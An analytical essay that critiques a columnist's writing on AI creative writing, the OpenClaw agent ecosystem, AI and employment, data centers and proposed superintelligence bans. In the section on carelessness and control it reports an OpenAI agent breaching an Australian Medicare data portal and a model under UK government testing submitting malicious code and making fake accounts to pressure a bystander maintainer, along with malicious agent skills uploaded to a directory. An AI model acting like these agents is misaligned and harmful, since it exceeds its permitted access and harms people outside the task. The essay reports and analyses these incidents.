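In *AI-Generated Poetry Is Indistinguishable from Human-Written Poetry* (2024), Porter and Machery showed 1,634 people poems by famous poets and imitations by an early version of ChatGPT. Participants correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written a poem 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. A second group rated the imitations more highly than the poets' work. Most participants did not read poetry regularly, and they may have preferred the imitations because those poems were easier to understand.

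Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested a case closer to Elgan's example. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, writers trained in graduate writing programs competed with AI models at imitating award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. When the models had only instructions and examples, expert readers strongly preferred the human versions, and ordinary readers were divided. Elgan is thus right about the prose most people get from a chatbot, at least when experts are judging. The researchers then trained ChatGPT on one author's complete works at a time, typically for $81 per author. After this training, the experts preferred the machine's passages for both quality and style.

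That result refutes the point about Hemingway, Fitzgerald and Twain. Although imitating one of them excludes the other two, a company can train a separate version for each, and Hemingway himself did not write like Twain. A better defense is that the human competitors were also imitating someone else, so the study did not test whether a machine can develop its own voice. It also did not test novels.

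Elgan's confidence that people notice what is "off" is also hard to reconcile with his fear of AI companions, which he says imitate humans well enough to hijack users' emotions. The two views are compatible only if people can recognize a fake and become attached to it anyway, as many Replika users presumably do.

The wish to hear from someone who has really smelled chamomile remains. Better AI prose cannot satisfy it, because it concerns where the words came from. But the blind tests suggest that readers often cannot tell their source from the words alone, so they depend on writers to be honest about how they wrote them.

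## AI agents, jobs and regulation

### OpenClaw and the services around it

Elgan's fullest treatment of AI agents is *OpenClaw*, his Computerworld column of February 6, 2026. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that runs on the user's computer. The software engineer Peter Steinberger started it in November 2025 as a weekend project called Clawdbot. He wrote it by "vibe coding", telling an AI model what the program should do and letting the model produce the code. He renamed it Moltbot on January 27, after a trademark request from Anthropic, and OpenClaw on January 30. Willison (2026) posted entries from the project's code history that confirm both dates.

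Users give OpenClaw orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The program passes each order to a language model, usually from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, then carries out the steps on the user's computer. It can clear an inbox, manage a calendar or check in for a flight. A writer for Scientific American who installed it had to choose a name, a personality and a "vibe" for the agent, so even this fairly technical tool has a little in common with the products of the attachment economy.

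Elgan was more worried about three services that appeared around OpenClaw within four days. Steinberger opened the first, ClawHub, on January 28 as a public directory of "skills", text files that give an agent new abilities. Citing researchers at Koi, Elgan wrote that 341 of them were malicious. All but six tried to infect Apple computers with the same malware, so the number probably reflects a few groups uploading one attack many times. Elgan did not say how many skills the directory held, so the odds of picking a malicious one are unclear.

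The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook the same day. It resembles Reddit, except that only agents may post, comment and vote, while people watch. Some press coverage treated it as a society of machines with its own religion. Elgan thought this was nonsense. He said that most agents posted because their owners had heard of the site and told them to, and that most viral posts were staged or faked. Three days earlier, Binns (2026) had argued in *OpenClaw and Moltbook* that both OpenClaw and Moltbook were less new than they felt.

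Elgan also repeated a claim, from a report he did not name, that 99% of Moltbook's 1.5 million agent accounts were fake, and added that the site had only about 17,000 human users. The two figures probably reflect the same finding, since 17,000 is 1.1% of 1.5 million. If so, the accounts were called fake only because users had registered an average of about 88 agents each.

Three days after Moltbook's launch, Alexander Liteplo launched RentAHuman, a site where AI agents hire people. To get a physical task done, such as collecting a package, an agent searches for people by location, skill and hourly rate, books one and pays in cryptocurrency. By February 4, according to Elgan, more than 40,400 people had registered and 46 agents were connected, or almost 880 people for every agent. He gave no source for either number, and both probably come from the site's own counters. He also didn't report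 how many jobs had been completed. The column's headline describes "humans taking orders from bots", but nearly all of these people were still waiting for an order. Any order they received would usually have started with another person, whose agent passed it on.

### Carelessness and control

Elgan blamed carelessness for all of this. He took the word from *Careless People*, Sarah Wynn-Williams's 2025 book about Meta, and wrote of a "Carelessness Industrial Complex" that rewards indifference with money and power. In his account, Steinberger released a powerful but insecure program, then added a directory without the security checks that Apple and Google run on their app stores. Tens of thousands of users installed the program, many on computers they used for work. Schlicht and Liteplo then built sites where the agents could meet one another and hire people.

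Others agreed with Elgan about OpenClaw's security. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, blamed "insecure design, and inexperienced users" for vulnerabilities including exposed API keys, which programs use like passwords to access online services. IBM reported doubts about whether OpenClaw had enough guardrails for use at work, although IBM has a reason to raise them because it sells companies a safer alternative. The DeepLearning.AI article is less critical of users than Elgan was, reporting that many ran OpenClaw on a separate machine to protect their private data. Neither source gives the number of users who were careful or careless.

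Elgan asked who would be to blame when something went wrong, but he did not answer. It is easy to blame the criminals who uploaded malware, but harder to assign blame when an agent harms a stranger while carrying out a lawful request. Steinberger had warned that OpenClaw was a hobby project that users must configure carefully, which Elgan took as a refusal of responsibility. The warning is a fair reply to a user who ignored it, but the stranger never saw it. The user, who chose to give the agent access, is a more obvious person to hold liable than Steinberger. Elgan's list of careless people also leaves out the companies that supply the language models, even though the models largely determine what an agent does and the companies charge for much of that use.

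His column also contradicts itself. He insisted that people were behind Moltbook's posts and that the site was "not an autonomous machine society", but a few paragraphs later he described it as a place where agents pass tasks to one another, collaborate and learn. He also warned there of AI "running wild with zero concept of ethics, morality or legality". That warning can be reconciled with his earlier explanation, because a person can set an agent a task and still lose control over how the agent does it.

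Later incidents in 2026 fit that reading. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable". In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted.

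In the UK case, people had set up the test and switched off the model's cyber safeguards, but nobody had told it to attack a bystander. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. The model could state the moral objection but acted against it anyway, so "zero concept of ethics" is the wrong diagnosis. This behavior is more worrying than ignorance because teaching the model the rule again would not help.

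Neither agent was OpenClaw. One belonged to a leading AI company, and a government institute was testing the other, so what might be called carelessness is not confined to hobbyists. Institutions are also more likely than hobbyists to publish their failures, so the hobbyists' record may look better than it is. Elgan's question about blame is easier to answer in the Medicare case, because one company both built the model and ran the agent.

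### The machine gun analogy

Elgan is more relaxed about what AI will do to employment. In his March 11, 2026 blog post "AI is like a machine gun for your mind", he argued that AI will not shrink workforces and will probably enlarge them. He began with Richard Gatling, who in 1862 patented a hand-cranked gun that let one operator fire 200 rounds a minute. Gatling reasoned that armies would need far fewer soldiers if one gun could do the work of a hundred. But the number of soldiers who fought grew from 3.7 million in the American Civil War to 65 million in World War I and 127 million in World War II.

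Elgan thinks competition will stop companies from using AI the way he says people expect, to produce the same output with fewer employees. Some companies will use the gain in productivity to produce more, he wrote, and a company that halves its staff to make the same amount as before "will be crushed" by one that keeps its staff and doubles its output. He expects that companies will need even more employees, with greater skills, to keep up.

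The military figures are a poor starting point because they compare one country's civil war with two world wars. Among Americans alone, the share of the population that served did not rise steadily. It was at least a tenth in the Civil War, less than 5% in World War I, and about 12% in World War II. Elgan concedes that many other factors played a role. The larger problem is that a company has to sell what its workers produce, whereas a government at war will pay for as much firepower as it can get.

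Suppose a company has 100 workers who make 100 units. AI doubles each worker's output, and the company passes on the whole saving by halving its price. The number of workers it then needs depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^*e*. Each worker now makes two units, so the company needs 100 × 2^*e* ÷ 2 workers.

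| Elasticity of demand | Units sold at half the price | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 |
| 1 | 200 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 141 |

Elgan's conclusion holds only where elasticity is above 1. That may be true of software, since cheaper software has tended to create uses for more of it. It is probably not true of auditing, because a company needs its annual accounts audited only once, however cheap the audit becomes. The calculation also favors his conclusion by assuming that customers get the entire saving. If the company kept its old price, it would still sell 100 units and would need only 50 workers.

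Elgan's point about rivals is correct as far as it goes, but his argument still fails, because each company can be right to expand while total employment in the industry falls. Suppose there are two such companies, with 200 workers between them, in a market where elasticity is 0.5. At half the price, customers buy 283 units in total. If the first company keeps all its staff and makes 200 units, the second can sell only 83 and needs 41 workers. The company that kept its staff has beaten its competitor, as Elgan predicts, but 59 of the 200 jobs have disappeared.

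The analogy also assumes an operator, since a machine gun needs someone to fire it. Elgan expects AI to bring "greater impact per person" without reducing the number of people. That describes a chatbot used by an employee fairly well, but it describes agents less well, because companies buy them largely so that nobody has to carry out each step. Elgan had written about that kind of software a month earlier.

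### AI-washing

In the same post, Elgan dismissed companies' claims that AI was already causing layoffs. He called this AI-washing, meaning that employers blame AI for cuts that he attributed to inflation, tariffs and market uncertainty. He said he had not seen "one shred of evidence" that AI was responsible, but he offered no evidence for the other causes either. His suspicion is still reasonable, because a chief executive sounds more forward-looking when attributing layoffs to AI than when admitting to weak sales.

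Three later studies give him partial support. *No Widespread Displacement*, by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) of Stanford, did not find AI displacing workers generally, but it did find that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, companies have cut permanent hiring of young people more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but the Banque de France (2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young people in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026).

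The Canadian result fits Elgan's view best, since a general slump hits inexperienced applicants first whether or not AI can do their work. The Stanford and French results are harder for him to explain, because inflation and tariffs affect the whole economy and alone do not explain a larger drop in occupations exposed to AI. That gap is more than a shred of evidence that AI caused it, but it is not proof, because those occupations may share some other weakness, such as the end of a hiring boom in office and technology jobs.

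Elgan was writing about layoffs, but these studies suggest that AI's effect on jobs may appear in reduced hiring instead. A company can stop recruiting junior staff without announcing it or blaming AI. Elgan could therefore be right that executives exaggerate AI's part in their layoffs but wrong to infer that AI has cost few people work. By his own account, his longer-term forecast remains untested, because in March he also saw no sign that AI was raising productivity in general.

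### Data centers

That autumn, Elgan wrote about the politics of AI in three paid issues of Machine Society, on data centers, superintelligence and China. Reletter displays their openings.

In "Data centers are theft", dated September 23, Elgan called data center construction "the big new issue of this political season". He was right. The City of Detroit (2026) counted 25 canceled data center projects in the United States in 2025, up from eight in the previous two years combined. In April 2026 a small Wisconsin city passed a referendum limiting AI data centers, which Common Dreams described as the first of its kind. On November 3, voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Elected officials are more divided. CBS News' *After mayor rejects Minneapolis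 data center regulations ordinance, city council takes step* reports that the Minneapolis mayor vetoed the council's data center rules and the council failed to override him.

The opening does not say what data centers steal or from whom. Opponents usually complain about higher utility bills, water use and air pollution. If a data center raises its neighbors' electricity bills, the neighbors are paying part of its costs. That is unfair, but it is theft only as a figure of speech, and regulators can fix it by charging the data center more. The writer says in his first lines that he likes data centers and dislikes theft, so this solution would suit him.

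### Banning superintelligence

On October 14, Elgan asked "Can superintelligent AI be banned?" and told readers that one Midwestern city wanted to outlaw it. The city is almost certainly Bloomington, Indiana, whose council voted 7–0 three weeks later to prohibit distributing and deploying superintelligence within city limits. Dave Rollo, the councilmember who sponsored the ordinance, had withdrawn an earlier resolution after Indiana University weighed in, according to The B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington resolution on hazards of general AI withdrawn*. He won a 9–0 vote for a new resolution in June 2026.

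Rollo's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to improve its own technology without continuous human supervision. The city could impose civil penalties or refer violations to the county prosecutor, according to WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). The ordinance would not stop anyone from developing superintelligence elsewhere, and a dangerous system in another state would threaten Bloomington just as much. Its practical value is as an example, and local leaders said they hoped other cities and higher levels of government would follow.

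Bloomington Mayor Kerry Thomson refused to sign the superintelligence ban on November 19, which under Indiana law amounts to a veto. In her statement, printed in full in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), she asked how the city would identify violations and what authority it had to regulate them. She was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring private digital activity, and she worried about discouraging researchers and investors. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that Rollo had anticipated the concern about research at a council meeting the evening before the veto. He said that the ban was "emphatically not" about the AI that local businesses and the university use. The council could override the veto on December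 2 with six of its nine votes.

Thomson's doubt about authority applies to any city. Support Democracy's *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI* describes state bills, most based on a model from the conservative American Legislative Exchange Council, that would set a very high legal standard for local restrictions on AI. A national ban would avoid that problem. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one on September 3, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to do so. Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) reports that the bill that followed would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

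Elgan opened the issue by stating that "the consensus is that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity". Bloomington's June resolution, *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), collects much of the evidence for such a consensus. More than 600 researchers and public figures have signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has called the threat imminent, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. But the council listed only people who are worried, and the statement does not record how many experts declined to sign it. One of the resolution's footnotes cites Elon Musk's view that Moltbook was the beginning of the "singularity", although Elgan thought it was people pretending to be robots.

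A better test is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers about the long-term effects of advanced AI. The median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something comparably bad, and more than a third of respondents gave at least 10%. Elgan's sentence is therefore defensible if "could" means that many experts see a real possibility. But readers may easily take him to mean that experts agree superintelligence would probably destroy humanity, and there is no such consensus. Experts also disagree about a ban. In Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), the MIT professor Max Tegmark argued for prohibiting superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, and the policy analyst Dean Ball argued against the prohibition.

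The case for banning superintelligence does not depend on a high probability of extinction, since even a small chance is a very large risk. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, also argues that no country has an interest in building something that could wipe out humanity, so each would have its own reason to keep to a treaty. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the objection that nobody can stop a technology, arguing that governments already forbid private companies to enrich uranium without oversight, however useful cheap energy would be.

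The uranium comparison works only if governments can detect what they are trying to control. The largest AI models need huge data centers, which are hard to hide, but better methods could reduce how much computing a developer needs. Critics cited in Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* argue that a ban would be unenforceable and would drive the research underground or to less trustworthy states. Superintelligence is also hard to define. There is no agreed threshold for a system that does not yet exist, and a regulator who waits until a model has clearly crossed one will act too late. A useful ban would therefore have to cover the training of powerful but ordinary AI, which would make it much more expensive than Rollo suggests.

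### Competing with China

The October 4 issue, "Let's compete with China on AI social impact", also responds to the fear that another country would build superintelligence first. Elgan wrote that Washington and Silicon Valley were obsessed with beating China to AI supremacy and asked whether that was "really the right race". In the title, he proposes competing instead on how AI affects each country's society.

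A contest over social impact would be harder to judge than one over capability, which has benchmarks. Social impact includes employment, education, loneliness and much else, and governments would disagree about what counts as winning. Elgan's own example of parents who use AI to shame their adult children into marriage suggests that China is not an obvious model either. Still, a country can reduce the harm AI does to its own people without waiting for its rival to agree. A ban on superintelligence would need that agreement, because one country that ignored it could put all the others at risk.
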